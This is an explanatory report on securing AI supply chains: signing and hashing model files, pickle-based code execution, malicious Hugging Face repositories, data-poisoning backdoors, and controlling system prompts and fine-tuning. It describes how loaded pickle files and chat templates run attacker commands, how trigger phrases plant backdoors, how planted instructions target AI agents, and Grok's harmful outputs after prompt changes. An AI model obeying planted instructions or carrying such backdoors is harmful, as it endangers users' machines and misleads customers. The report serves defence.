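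CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition for AI security, distinguishes between the kinds of claims a publisher can sign about a model. An integrity claim states that the model has a certain fingerprint. A provenance claim states which process and inputs produced it, and a property claim might give its score on a test. The signature ties each claim to a named person or company, which makes a false claim traceable but doesn't prevent it. The recipient still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

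| Question | Main safeguards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the publisher released? | Hashes and a signature | The publisher released a bad file |
| How did the publisher make it? | Signed records of data, parent models and processing; a bill of materials | The record is false or incomplete |
| Is it safe to open? | Formats that hold only data; scanners; an isolated test machine | The scanner misses an attack, or the loading program has a flaw |
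| Is it safe to rely on? | Tests of the model's behaviour | The tests never hit the phrase that sets off a backdoor |

### One changed byte

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash. With SHA-256, a common method, nobody has found a way to make a different file with the same hash.

Suppose a publisher splits a model into three weight files and adds a settings file and a chat template, which determines how software formats a conversation as text for the model. The publisher's tool hashes each file and lists the names and hashes in a file called a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds. This one signature covers all five files, and it is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model files.

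The recipient's tool first checks the signature with the publisher's public key. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. If someone has changed one byte in the second weight file, the comparison might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 4be1…90c7 | 4be1…90c7 | Match |
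| Weights, part 2 | a03f…17d2 | e95c…6b08 | Mismatch |
| Weights, part 3 | 71d8…c4aa | 71d8…c4aa | Match |
| Settings | 0c66…f31e | 0c66…f31e | Match |
| Chat template | d92b…5870 | d92b…5870 | Match |

One hash mismatch is enough to reject the whole model. It shows which file was altered, but not where or by how much, because changing even one byte produces an unrelated hash.

An attacker who alters the weights could put their new hash into the manifest, but the publisher's signature would fail. The attacker could also sign the altered manifest with their own key, which would produce a valid signature from the wrong person. The recipient therefore has to specify whose signature to accept. Users of the open-source tool described in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) have to configure this themselves because the developers found no sensible default.

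CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, then verifying the signature right after download and again just before loading. The later check catches a file that an intruder altered in the company's own storage. Because each file has its own hash, 20 machines could split the checking of a 2-terabyte model and cut the time from about 17 minutes to under one. A program with write access could still change a file between the check and the load, so the company also has to keep the storage read-only.

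The manifest has to include everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs only the weights and leaves out templates and auxiliary files. Signing the whole bundle, and checking it when the model runs, stops the attack, but the paper reports that open model sites rarely do this because people treat templates as ordinary settings that anyone may adjust. Recipients should also reject files on disk that are missing from the manifest, since an attacker could add a script without changing any signed file.

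### Keys, identities and adoption

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for these signatures in June 2025. It works with any model format and lets the publisher choose the keys, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

Publishers traditionally sign models with a private key that they keep for years. Anyone who steals the key can sign altered models until the publisher notices and withdraws it. A hardware device that signs without releasing the key makes the key harder to copy, and Sigstore's tool supports such devices. The publisher still has to limit who can request signatures from the device.

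Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets publishers avoid long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate. The service records the signature in a public log that people can add to but not edit. A thief who takes over the account can still sign, so the log only helps if the publisher monitors it for unauthorized signatures.

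Signing protects against a download site altering a model only if the recipient also has a trustworthy way to learn the publisher's identity, so CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is too strong. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download NVIDIA's certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and verification could still succeed. A company that downloads models can avoid this by confirming the certificate once through another channel and keeping its own copy.

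NVIDIA has signed all its own models in that catalogue, called NGC, since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, so the signature would not reveal changes an insider made to the weights between training and signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment by Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, in which the site signs each model automatically at upload, using the account's identity. This spares authors any extra work but proves only which account uploaded the file, so someone who hijacked the account would also get a valid signature.

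The signing tool was still labeled "alpha", meaning early software, in October 2025. A company that downloads weights from open sites will often find no signature from the publisher. It can record the hashes of its first copy to detect later changes, but they cannot show that the first copy was genuine. Hashes on the download page are only slightly better, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably edit the page too.

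### Files that run code when they open

A file can match its hash and still run malicious code on the computer that opens it. Python's pickle format, which many older models use, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the model, and a small interpreter carries them out one at a time. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it with inputs stored in the file. Normally, these instructions rebuild the model's tables of weights. In an attack described in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), they instead fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs while the model loads, before anyone uses it.

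Adapters can carry the same attack. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes two pickle files on Hugging Face with names typical of adapters. When Ali loaded them in a controlled test, they ran commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it at the time of Ali's report.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent weight files from running code. Each file begins with a description of every table of weights, including its name, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. Trail of Bits, a security company, spent two weeks reviewing the format for *SafeTensors* (2023). According to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, by EleutherAI, a research group that helped commission the audit, the review found no critical flaw that would let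 a file run code, although the specification was imprecise in places. A short review from 2023 can't show that every later version of the software is safe, but the format's simple design leaves far less to attack.

Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Publishers often keep a pickle copy beside the safetensors version for older software. *PickleBall* (2025) reported 1.70 billion monthly downloads from repositories with both formats. A company that copies a whole repository may receive the dangerous version along with the safe one, so it should download only the files it needs.

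Scanners can inspect a pickle file before anyone opens it, but they make many mistakes. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in Qin and colleagues' tests, including all 21 that the site had labelled unsafe. Another scanner, ModelScan, raised far fewer false alarms but missed every sample of an attack that hides the name of the function it calls. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. This is promising, although they chose the files and discovered one of the attacks themselves. Refusing pickle files is simpler and has no drawback for most models.

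A safe weight format protects only the weight file, but some repositories also include Python programs that the model needs in order to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found such code with 36,697 of about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. GGUF, a normally safe format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the chat template inside the model file. According to JFrog, a software security company, a malicious template could run code when a user loaded the model with a version of the program llama-cpp-python older than 0.2.72.

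### Lineage, bills of materials and pinned versions

A hash check does not distinguish legitimate changes to a model from tampering. Fine-tuning can write new weights, merging combines the weights of several models, and quantisation stores them at lower precision. Each produces a new file that fails the check against the original manifest. This is common, because many people run a model that someone else has converted. In January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantised models, many of them redistributed by third parties, according to Pillar Security, which sells AI security products.

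CoSAI's solution is for whoever changes a model to sign the result, along with a record that links it to its parent. Suppose the bank with the mortgage assistant downloads a model, fine-tunes it and asks a host to quantise the result:

| Version | Hash | Parent | Who signs | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | A | None | Publisher | Training process and sources |
| Fine-tuned model | B | A | Bank | Training data, settings, person responsible |
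| Quantised model | C | B | Host | Tool version and settings |

If the published model turns out to have a backdoor, the host's record lets the bank trace the problem to version C, even though the two files have different hashes. Without that record, the bank would have only the host's claim that C came from B.

The bank may be able to check the quantisation by repeating it and comparing the hashes, since many methods should produce an identical file from the same tool, settings and input. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly because parallel chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which produces small rounding differences. The bank therefore has to rely on records its training system wrote during fine-tuning. An adapter stored separately leaves the base model's hash unchanged, so the record must list both files.

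A gap anywhere in a model's lineage makes the whole record less reliable. If the bank starts from a merged model whose maker never recorded the parent models, the bank's own lineage records will be incomplete, however carefully it keeps them.

A bill of materials for an AI system is an inventory that would list the base model, adapters, datasets and supporting software, with versions and hashes. CoSAI mentions SPDX, an international standard for software inventories, as one possible format. When someone reports a malicious adapter, the company can search the inventory for it instead of asking every team, though the inventory detects nothing by itself. Its main weakness is vague entries such as "public web data", which is true of many models and of little use to an investigator. The tools were also immature in mid-2025, when OpenSSF still listed automatic AI bills of materials among its future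 plans for the Kaggle work.

Both the inventory and the software should refer to an exact version of the model, because a repository's owner can change the files behind its name at any time. Pinning a model means specifying the identifier of one revision, so that every server loads the same files until the company decides to change them. Pinning also prevents corrections from arriving automatically, so someone has to review new versions.

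According to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, an attacker uploaded two GGUF models within days of each other, starting on 14 November 2026. Both had a malicious program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models doesn't read, but nothing yet started it. On 26 November the attacker changed the chat templates. A company that had pinned the first revision would still have had the hidden program on its disks, but not the template that made it dangerous.

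The new template made the model begin every answer with a command to extract and run the program. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported that chatting with the model did not infect users unless they ran the command themselves. Three other repositories carried instructions aimed at AI agents, which might have run a command without asking. The security researcher Düzgün found only these five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, but people had downloaded them 2,428 times.

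### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS, with almost the same description. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a script called loader.py that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers.

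The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). HiddenLayer thought these figures were almost certainly inflated, so they are a poor guide to the number of victims. Because such figures can be inflated, popularity is also poor evidence that a model is genuine.

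Safetensors would not have helped, because the page told users to run the script. A rule to accept any signed model would not have helped either, because the attacker could have signed the files as Open-OSS. A rule to accept only OpenAI's signature would have stopped the download, provided that OpenAI signed the real model. Following a link from OpenAI's own website would also have prevented it.

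Pinning could also have missed changes to this malware. The script fetched its next command from a public web page, and the attacker could change that command without editing the repository, so the hash of loader.py would have stayed the same. A company that permits scripts in a model repository therefore has to check what they download as well as whether anyone has altered them.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

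In both cases the attacker was the publisher. An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign a harmful model if someone planted a backdoor through the training data. The hashes match, the signature is valid, and the provenance record may be accurate, because the publisher did train the model on the sources it lists.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a study of how many malicious training documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean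 data as the smallest.

This matters because defenders might reasonably assume that an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be very difficult for a large model. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 poisoned documents are one in four million. A bill of materials could correctly name the collection without revealing that it contains them.

The study doesn't show that every backdoor is this easy to plant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one, such as writing subtly insecure code, may take more documents. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than trillion-parameter models such as Kimi K3, and an attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Even so, the result weakens the idea that size alone protects a model.

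Ordinary tests can't rule out a backdoor, because they show only how the model responds to the inputs testers chose, and a backdoor is designed to stay inactive on those. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases, which would take about 32 years to test at a million per second. Triggers can also be longer or depend on the subject of the conversation.

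Better methods look for signs of a backdoor, such as phrases that change the model's answers unusually strongly or odd patterns in its internal calculations. Their developers can test them reliably only on models whose backdoors they already know about, often because they planted them. A method that finds those backdoors may miss one of a different design. A positive result is a good reason to reject a model, but a negative result only makes a backdoor less likely. Malware scanners don't help, because they look for dangerous instructions in the file and a backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

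A company can instead limit the damage by choosing publishers that control their training data, giving the model few permissions, and having a person or a separate program approve consequential actions. If the bank's assistant can only quote fees, a backdoor can make it mislead customers but can't make it move their money.

### An intake procedure for a downloaded model

The checks should be stricter for a model with more power. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) proposes scoring that power from 0 to 3. The company then scores how exactly it has identified the model, how tightly it controls the way in, and how quickly it could withdraw the model. Each of these three scores should be at least as high as the score for power. An experiment on a laptop with no passwords stored on it might need only a 1, while a model that affects customers would need a 3. This is one independent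 researcher's proposal, but it gives a company a reason not to impose the full procedure on every experiment.

For a model that will serve customers, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Find the official repository through the publisher's own website, and ignore download counts.
2. Pin an exact revision and copy only the necessary files into separate storage. Choose safetensors where possible, and refuse pickle files and custom code unless a specialist has reviewed them.
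3. Verify the publisher's signature against an identity confirmed through another channel, and check that the manifest covers every file. If there is no signature, record that the model's origin is unproven.
4. Scan the files, look for data after the end of the weights, and read the chat template.
5. Load the model on an isolated machine with no passwords and no internet access. Watch for attempts to start other programs or open connections, then test the model's behaviour.
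6. Enter the source, revision, hashes, parent models and approver in the bill of materials, and sign the approved bundle with the company's own key.
7. Let production servers load models only from the company's store, after checking that signature.
8. Repeat the scan, tests, inventory entry and company signature whenever someone fine-tunes, merges or quantises the model.

The company's own signature is especially useful for models that arrived unsigned. It lets every server confirm that it is loading the files the company examined, though it can't prove where those files came from.

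Several signs suggest that the procedure has failed:

| Sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A hash differs when a server loads the model | Damage, tampering or an unrecorded change | Block the model and keep the file for investigation |
| A production server downloads from a public site | Someone bypassed the company's store | Cut the connection and find out which files arrived |
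| A running model or adapter is missing from the inventory | Someone skipped the approval | Remove it until someone has checked it |
| The signing log contains an entry nobody recognises | A stolen key or account | Withdraw the key and review everything it signed |
| Fixed test questions get different answers, though nobody recorded a change | A new template, adapter, loading program or level of precision | Compare the whole bundle with the approved one |
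| Loading a model starts another program | Malicious code | Disconnect the machine |

If malicious code has already run, deleting the model is not enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* relays HiddenLayer's advice that users who ran the fake repository's files should treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it before logging in to anything from it, and replace every password and access key stored on it.

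Failures of the check itself are harder to notice, because a server that has stopped verifying signatures works normally. An engineer may have switched verification off during an outage and forgotten to turn it back on. The company can test for this by changing one byte in a copy of an approved model and confirming that a test server with the production settings refuses to load it.

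## Protecting the system prompt

A company can verify every file of a model and still give its customers a faulty assistant, because the system prompt usually reaches the model separately, with each request. The publisher's signature on the model files doesn't cover a prompt that the application builder writes later. Many builders make the mistake of trying to keep the prompt secret, and some also wrongly rely on it to stop the model from doing things it must never do. It is safer to treat the prompt as configuration, like any other setting that changes how a product behaves. The company then has to ensure that the model receives the approved text and design the rest of the product so that a leaked prompt does little harm.

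### The argument about secrecy

According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of ten major risks for language-model applications, a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. The leak itself is rarely the real problem. For example, developers may have put a database password in the prompt, or explained there which users count as administrators and let the model decide who is one. Hiding the prompt would not correct either mistake.

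The case for secrecy is partly commercial. Zhou and colleagues observe that developers increasingly treat system prompts as intellectual property. A team may spend months adjusting a prompt in response to customer complaints, and a competitor who obtained it could skip much of that work. *Module 7*, training material from the security company F5, compares a leaked prompt to leaked source code. Secrecy can also hinder attackers, since a prompt may show them which requests the model refuses, which tools it can use and what kind of database is behind it.

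However, people can often recover a prompt by using the product. Even without the exact wording, OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the rules by watching how the assistant responds. Secrecy may therefore delay an attacker or a competitor, but a company can't depend on it. The commercial argument is the better of the two because a delay has some value in business. A company can reasonably keep its prompt unpublished and limit which employees can read it, as long as it doesn't rely on these measures for security.

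Before release, a company can imagine that a competitor has the full prompt and list everything the company would have to change that day. Anything on the list should be kept outside the prompt. A password, for example, belongs in the program that operates the tool. The model can then call that program to look up an order without receiving the password.

### A refund limit of 100 euros

OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A refund limit poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an online shop's assistant can issue refunds, and its prompt tells it to approve claims of up to 100 euros and pass larger ones to an employee. To issue a refund, the model writes a request with the order number and amount, and the shop's software sends it to the payment service.

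A system prompt limits refunds to 100 euros, and a customer wants 400 euros back for a coat. The model ignores the limit, by mistake or because the customer has persuaded it, and requests the full amount. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the payment service receives a valid request from an authorised program and pays. If the service has its own limit, it rejects the request and puts the claim in an employee's queue. The conversation can't influence this check, which only compares the requested amount with the limit.

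| Event | Limit only in the prompt | Limit also in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt leaks | Customers learn the limit and can try to talk the model past it | Customers learn the limit but can't exceed it |
| The model ignores the prompt | The shop pays 400 euros | The service refuses, and an employee decides |
| An intruder changes 100 to 1,000 in the prompt | The assistant approves refunds of up to 1,000 euros | The service still refuses anything above 100 euros |

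The payment service needs a limit on the total refunded for each order and each customer, because five refunds of 80 euros on the same order add up to 400. It should also identify the customer from the login, since the model could pass on a false name.

A leak exposes the shop to losses even if the limit is well designed. Dishonest customers would learn that a claim for 99 euros never reaches an employee, and a thousand such claims would cost the shop 99,000 euros. The shop could have employees check a random sample of small claims, which works whether or not customers know the limit.

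The prompt should still mention the limit, or the assistant will promise refunds that the payment service refuses. But if the shop raises the limit to 150 euros in the payment service and forgets to update the prompt, the assistant will keep sending claims for 120 euros to employees. The software can prevent this by copying the current limit from the payment service into the prompt.

OWASP recommends this separation for any rule that must hold without exception, such as who may see or change which records. If an AI agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the rights it needs. The shop could have one agent that reads orders and answers questions, and another that can only request refunds.

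OWASP also advises against controlling the model's behaviour through prompts where possible, but this is harder to follow because a payment service cannot enforce a rule such as keeping a polite tone. For the bank's mortgage assistant, a separate program could compare every fee in an answer with the current price list, but it might not detect a misleading explanation of a correct fee. The prompt remains the main control for rules like these, so an unauthorised change to it can do real damage even in a well-designed product.

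### Making sure that the approved prompt is the one in use

Software teams already have most of the tools they need, because they protect program code in much the same way. For a prompt, the procedure could be:

1. Keep the prompt in a version-control system, which records every change with its author, date and reason.
2. Set the system to reject a change until a second person has approved it, with no exception for managers or administrators.
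3. Allow only the release program to write to the place from which the assistant loads its prompt. The assistant itself needs only to read it.
4. Test each new version on a fixed set of conversations. Repeat each one several times, because a model can answer the same question differently.
5. Compute the hash of the approved text and store it where the people and programs that edit prompts can't change it.
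6. Have the application compute the hash of the prompt it is about to send, compare it with the approved one and record the result.
7. If the hashes differ, alert the security team and return to the last approved version.

Suppose an intruder gets into the bank's prompt store and deletes the line about fees. When the next customer asks a question, the application finds that the prompt's hash no longer matches the approved version's. It loads an approved copy from a separate location and alerts an engineer, and the customer gets a normal answer. Without this check, the assistant might quote outdated fees until someone complained.

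Even an extra space or a different line ending changes the hash, so the release program and the application have to process the text in exactly the same way. Otherwise the check will raise false alarms, and someone may be tempted to switch it off. The list of approved hashes should cover only the current version of the prompt and the one to fall back on. If it covered every version the company had ever approved, an intruder could reinstall an old prompt that lacked an important restriction, and the check would pass.

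Requiring a second reviewer can be difficult in an emergency, since an engineer who discovers a harmful prompt at night may be alone. The company can let one person restore the last approved version but still require two people to approve any new text. It should also test that version regularly, because it might refer to a tool that is no longer available.

A matching hash shows that the company approved the text, but not that the text is good. An intruder who controls the application can also disable the comparison, so a separate monitoring program should check a sample of the prompts. If an outside host runs the model, the builder can check only what it sends and has to trust the host not to change or add anything afterwards.

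### McKinsey's internal assistant

Restricting write access is harder when the prompt is in the same database as everything else. In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall claimed to have found this arrangement at the consulting firm McKinsey, whose employees use an internal assistant called Lilli. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an AI agent found 22 access points that required no login, one of which had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on the production database. CodeWall said that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole database, including Lilli's system prompts.

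McKinsey responded on 11 March in *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026). It confirmed only part of this account:

| Subject | CodeWall's claim | McKinsey's response |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Access to the database without a login | Confirmed a vulnerability, without describing it |
| The repair | McKinsey closed the open access points on 2 March, a day after CodeWall's first email | Fixed the issue within hours |
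| The data | 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files within reach | Found no evidence that anyone unauthorised had accessed client data or confidential client information |
| The prompts | An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command | No comment in the statement |

CodeWall did not claim to have changed a prompt. It sells automated security testing, so it had an interest in making the discovery sound dramatic. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considered the flaw credible but noted that CodeWall had published no screenshots or technical proof. He also criticised the company for not clearly distinguishing what the agent could have reached from what it opened and what it copied. McKinsey's investigation concerned data that someone had accessed, so both accounts could be true. It is plausible that the prompts were writable, but this is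 unconfirmed.

CodeWall also claimed that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian thought this too absolute, because it depends on whether the company logs changes to its database and keeps earlier versions of its prompts. With the procedure above, the application would record a mismatch even if the intruder had erased the database's log.

In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo advises companies to look for prompts stored as ordinary, editable database entries. A company that has to keep prompts in a shared database can at least deny the search function's account write access to them. A flaw in the search function might then still expose employees' conversations, but an intruder couldn't use that account to change what the assistant tells everyone.

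### Grok's prompt changes in February and May 2025

A company's own staff can also change a prompt without permission. This happened in February 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when its chatbot Grok received an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users could read Grok's prompt and pointed out the new line, and xAI removed it.

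Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. This is a weak explanation, because a system that required a second approval would have held back the change regardless of where the employee had worked.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced xAI's statement, which called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had circumvented the company's existing review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person who made the change or explain how it got through.

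The statement gave no end time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* put the duration at several hours, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change.

xAI promised three improvements. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team watch for faulty answers around the clock. Only the additional checks would have stopped the May change before it reached users, and xAI did not describe them. An assessor could test them by asking the engineer with the most access rights to change one harmless word without anyone else's approval.

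### Prompts that software assembles for each request

The next failure began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated the code that supplied Grok's instructions and the update added a set of outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the problem the next morning. According to xAI's statement, which the website *Groks instructies* reposted, the company switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

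xAI then removed instructions experimentally to see which ones caused the behaviour. It blamed three. One encouraged Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a hateful thread, they led Grok to continue in the same tone. The second and third instructions look harmless on paper, so a reviewer might well have approved them. Tests on realistic threads would have had a better chance of exposing the problem.

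xAI said it normally tests the bot and its prompt before a release, but did not explain why those tests had missed the fault. They may not have included the instructions that the new code added. The company deleted these instructions, reran the posts and threads that had set off the bad answers, and added monitoring and further checks before release. It also said it had restructured the whole system.

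In a system like this, the main prompt file could match its approved hash the whole time, because the additional text comes from somewhere else. Many products build their prompts from several parts. The shop's software might start with a template, fill in the refund limit, add descriptions of the available tools and finish with passages from the returns policy. The result can be different for every customer, so the company can't compare it with a single approved hash. It has to check each part in a suitable way:

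| Part | Example from the shop | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The fixed instructions | Compare its hash with the current approved version |
| Tool descriptions | How to request a refund | Check the hash of each description, and reject tools that aren't on the approved list |
| Filled-in values | The refund limit | Accept only a number in the expected range, taken from the payment service |
| Retrieved text | The returns policy or a product review | Record the source and version, and give the text no power to authorise anything |
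| Assembly code | The program that puts the parts in order | Require a second reviewer, and test the finished prompt |

The application should check the assembled instructions again just before sending them, and reject the prompt if they contain a block that isn't on the current approved list. This would catch outdated instructions that a program had added by accident, provided the company had removed them from the list.

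Investigators must be able to reconstruct what the model received. For each answer, the application can record the versions of the template, tool descriptions and documents, along with the filled-in values and the order of the parts. Storing the complete prompt is simpler, but it creates another collection of customer data to protect.

Retrieved text is the hardest part to control. A hash can confirm that the returns policy is the approved one, but it can't show that a product review is safe, because any customer may write one. Zhou and colleagues rank the developer's instructions first, then the user's input, then outside content. Models don't reliably follow this order, so a review that contains instructions might still influence the assistant. The limit in the payment service would still protect the shop's money.

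Values filled into a system prompt can also create risks. In December 2024, Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, according to Willison's *13 posts tagged "xai"* (2026), a software developer's collected notes on the company. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that attackers could use these details to aim planted instructions at particular people. Builders should leave out any personal detail that the assistant doesn't need for its answer.

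### Publishing the prompt as a safeguard

After the May incident, xAI said that publishing Grok's prompts would let outsiders review every change to them. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a news report from May 2025, listed xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies checked that made their system prompts public.

The strongest evidence in favour of publishing prompts is the February incident, which users discovered because they could read the prompt. Babuschkin took this as proof that the system worked, although the change had already affected Grok's answers. Publication also helped outsiders follow a correction in July 2025. The new Grok 4 model had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, so xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. Willison could quote the new line from GitHub, and he also noticed a later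 three-word addition to another instruction.

But a published prompt may not be the one in use. When Grok began its antisemitic replies, Willison wrongly suspected two instructions in the public files. xAI later blamed different ones, including a line about political correctness. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line had never appeared in any prompt xAI had published. He called xAI's manual updates inadequate and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

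Automatic updates would still leave gaps if the company published only part of the prompt. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, xAI's public files are templates, so readers don't see the finished text that the model receives. The company may also publish prompts without their revision history. In July 2026 xAI released the code and prompts of Grok Build, its programming assistant, as a single change, so outsiders could read the current instructions but couldn't see how they had developed. Willison noted that one of the published prompts still included an instruction not to reveal its contents.

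Even a complete prompt explains only part of a model's behaviour. Willison relayed Ian Bicking's objection that it was credulous to blame the July replies on a prompt, because other companies' models would not go so far under similar instructions. Neither reported testing this, but the objection raises a reasonable doubt about xAI's own account.

Publishing a system prompt is most useful for a chatbot with millions of users, some of whom will read the changes and complain. The bank would gain much less, since hardly anyone would study the prompt of its mortgage assistant. The risk depends mostly on what the prompt contains. A company that has kept passwords and access rules out of it mainly lets competitors copy some of its work. In either case, publishing can't replace the second reviewer, because outsiders normally see a change only once it is in use.

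A company that wants to keep its system prompt private could have its release program publish only the hash and time of each new version. Outsiders would then know that someone had changed the prompt at 3:15 in the morning, but not how. An auditor with access to the text could later check it against the published hash. Like full publication, this would miss any instructions that another program added afterwards.

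## Controlling who can fine-tune a model

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour as much as a new system prompt can, but a second person cannot review the change simply by reading it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, explains that the company updates the model's weights using examples the customer uploads. The customer chooses those examples but never opens the weight file and may have no right to read it. Fine-tuning access is therefore a write permission on the model's behaviour, and a company should guard it as closely as the right to change a product's code.

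Suppose an employee of the bank uploads several hundred old conversations in which staff quoted mortgage fees from memory. The tuned assistant may learn to quote fees from memory too. Customers could then get wrong fees even though the system prompt still includes the instruction to use the current price list and its hash still matches the approved one.

### In-house training, a provider's service and open weights

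A developer that trains on its own machines controls every step, but no outside service limits its engineers' access to the model. An engineer with administrator rights on those machines can start a run without the official tool, so the developer has to enforce its rules on the storage and the computing cluster as well as in the tool.

When a provider offers fine-tuning as a service, the provider sets the rules and the customer decides which employees may use the account. Zhou and colleagues list customers who upload training data as one of six classes of attacker on a hosted model, because they could try to remove safety training or implant new behaviour.

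Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who retrains them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that anyone with a copy of the model can run, fine-tune and deploy it without relying on a provider. The paper also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that current techniques for making safeguards tamper-resistant are insufficient. A company that downloads the model can still apply strict rules to its own copy.

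Hosted models with fine-tuning services have the same weakness as openly released models, and Gomes concludes that restricting open releases addresses the wrong problem. But a provider can refuse a dataset, test the fine-tuned model and switch it off, and nobody can do that for a copy on someone else's computer. Gomes would move the control into the chips, which would record training runs and limit unregistered ones. This would take years at best, since the chips already in use would also have to be replaced or brought under the scheme.

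### Which models customers can still fine-tune

The large American providers mostly don't offer fine-tuning of their strongest models. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to its published timeline, it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new runs from everyone else on 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions shut down on 14 January, so a version trained on the last possible day would be usable for little more than a week.

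Microsoft sells access to many of the same models through its Foundry service. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and several open-weight models. GPT-5, then nine months old, could be fine-tuned only in a private preview.

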